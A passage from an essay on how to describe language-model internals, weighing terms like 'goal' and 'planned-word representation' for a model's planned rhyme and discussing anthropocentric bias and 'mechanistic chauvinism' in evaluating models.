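The word "goal" is the quickest way to tell a general reader that the earlier words set up the last one. Adding a few words can prevent most of the mistaken expectations: "For the length of one line, the network had something like the goal of ending with 'rabbit', though nobody has tested whether it would find another way to get there." This longer version still requires no technical knowledge.

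The commenter was wrong about "planned-word representation", which implies much less than "goal" does. The objection applies better to "target state", which replaces one word for an aim with another, and to "as-if goal", which keeps the word "goal". The commenter was also right that precise terms take readers some effort to understand. "Planned-word representation" seems the safest term for researchers, who can look up what "representation" means. A newspaper would probably do better to use "goal" and state its limits in the same sentence.

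Linguist Emily Bender and her colleague Nanna Inie would reject both. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), they recommend describing what people use a system for instead of what it can do. They expect new phrases to sound odd at first and then become normal. Their advice works well for a product description, where "people use Claude to write verse" is clear and leads readers to expect little. But such phrasing can't describe the rhyme result, because people already used Claude to write verse before anyone knew how it arrived at its rhymes.

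### When avoiding a human word is the mistake

People can misjudge machines even if they never describe them in human terms. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe a tendency to hold language models to human standards without good reason and to dismiss abilities that differ from human ones.

One form of this bias is to assume that a model that fails a test lacks the ability being tested. For example, researchers can test a model's grammar by asking it whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better English, or by comparing the probabilities it gives to the two sentences. Models often do better on the second test, because the first also requires an explicit judgement about grammar. Similarly, the Qwen-3 models that chose badly between "el" and "la" may still have represented the noun.

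Millière and Rathkopf call another form "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model's way of doing a task cannot be real competence if it differs from the way people do it. Their example is a network that learns a general way of adding numbers that no human uses. The network can still do new sums, which a list of memorised sums cannot. Likewise, a person's goal is not a vector of 4,096 numbers, but that is no reason to deny that a model has a goal. If the definition of a goal required neurons, no experiment on a language model could be evidence for or against its having one.

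Some differences from humans still matter. Williams's point about commitment concerns what Claude's states do, so it is a legitimate reason not to call them intentions. Millière and Rathkopf also warn against correcting one bias with its opposite. They point out that information researchers can decode from a network may contribute little to what the network does. The rhyme information at the line break in most open models is an example.

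The comparison can also distort how people see themselves. Capraro (2026), in *LLMorphism*, suggests that people who hear fluent language from a machine may conclude that human thought works the same way. Someone who reads a moving apology from a model that "only predicts words" might decide that a friend who apologises is only predicting words too. He accepts that people also predict and imitate, and objects only to treating this as a full account of how they think. He has no data yet on how common the mistake is.

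Millière and Rathkopf recommend starting with human concepts and revising them as experiments reveal how models work. "Goal" could be one of these starting concepts. It gave researchers a reason to look for a state that prepares for a later word, and they found one that seems to keep several possible endings available at once. If further experiments find more states of this kind, researchers may need a name for them that has no close human equivalent.
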